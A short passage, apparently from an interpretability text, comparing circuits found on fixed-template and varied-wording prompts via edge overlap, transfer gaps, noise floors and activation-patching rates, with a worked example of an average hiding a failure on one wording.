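The average overlap between a fixed-template circuit and a varied-wording circuit is 0.42, clearly below 0.56, so the search finds somewhat different edges for the two sets of prompts. But transfer falls short by only 0.02 in one direction and 0.03 in the other, both below the noise floor of 0.04. Patching the circuit's activations succeeds 92% of the time within a phrasing and 89% between phrasings, with similar results in both directions. The evidence so far favours one mechanism with interchangeable edges.

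The average of 0.83 could still hide a failure on one wording. Suppose the fixed-template circuit scores 0.90, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.61 on the four wordings, while the varied-wording circuit scores about 0.86 on each. With a quarter as many prompts per wording, the noise floor would rise to about 0.08. The circuits would still match on the first three wordings, but the gap of 0.25 on the fourth is too large to be noise, and the researcher should look there for a change like the adverb after "cabinet". Source-level evaluation could hide this failure, because keeping whole components might raise the 0.61 to 0.90 and make the fixed-template circuit seem to work on all four wordings.
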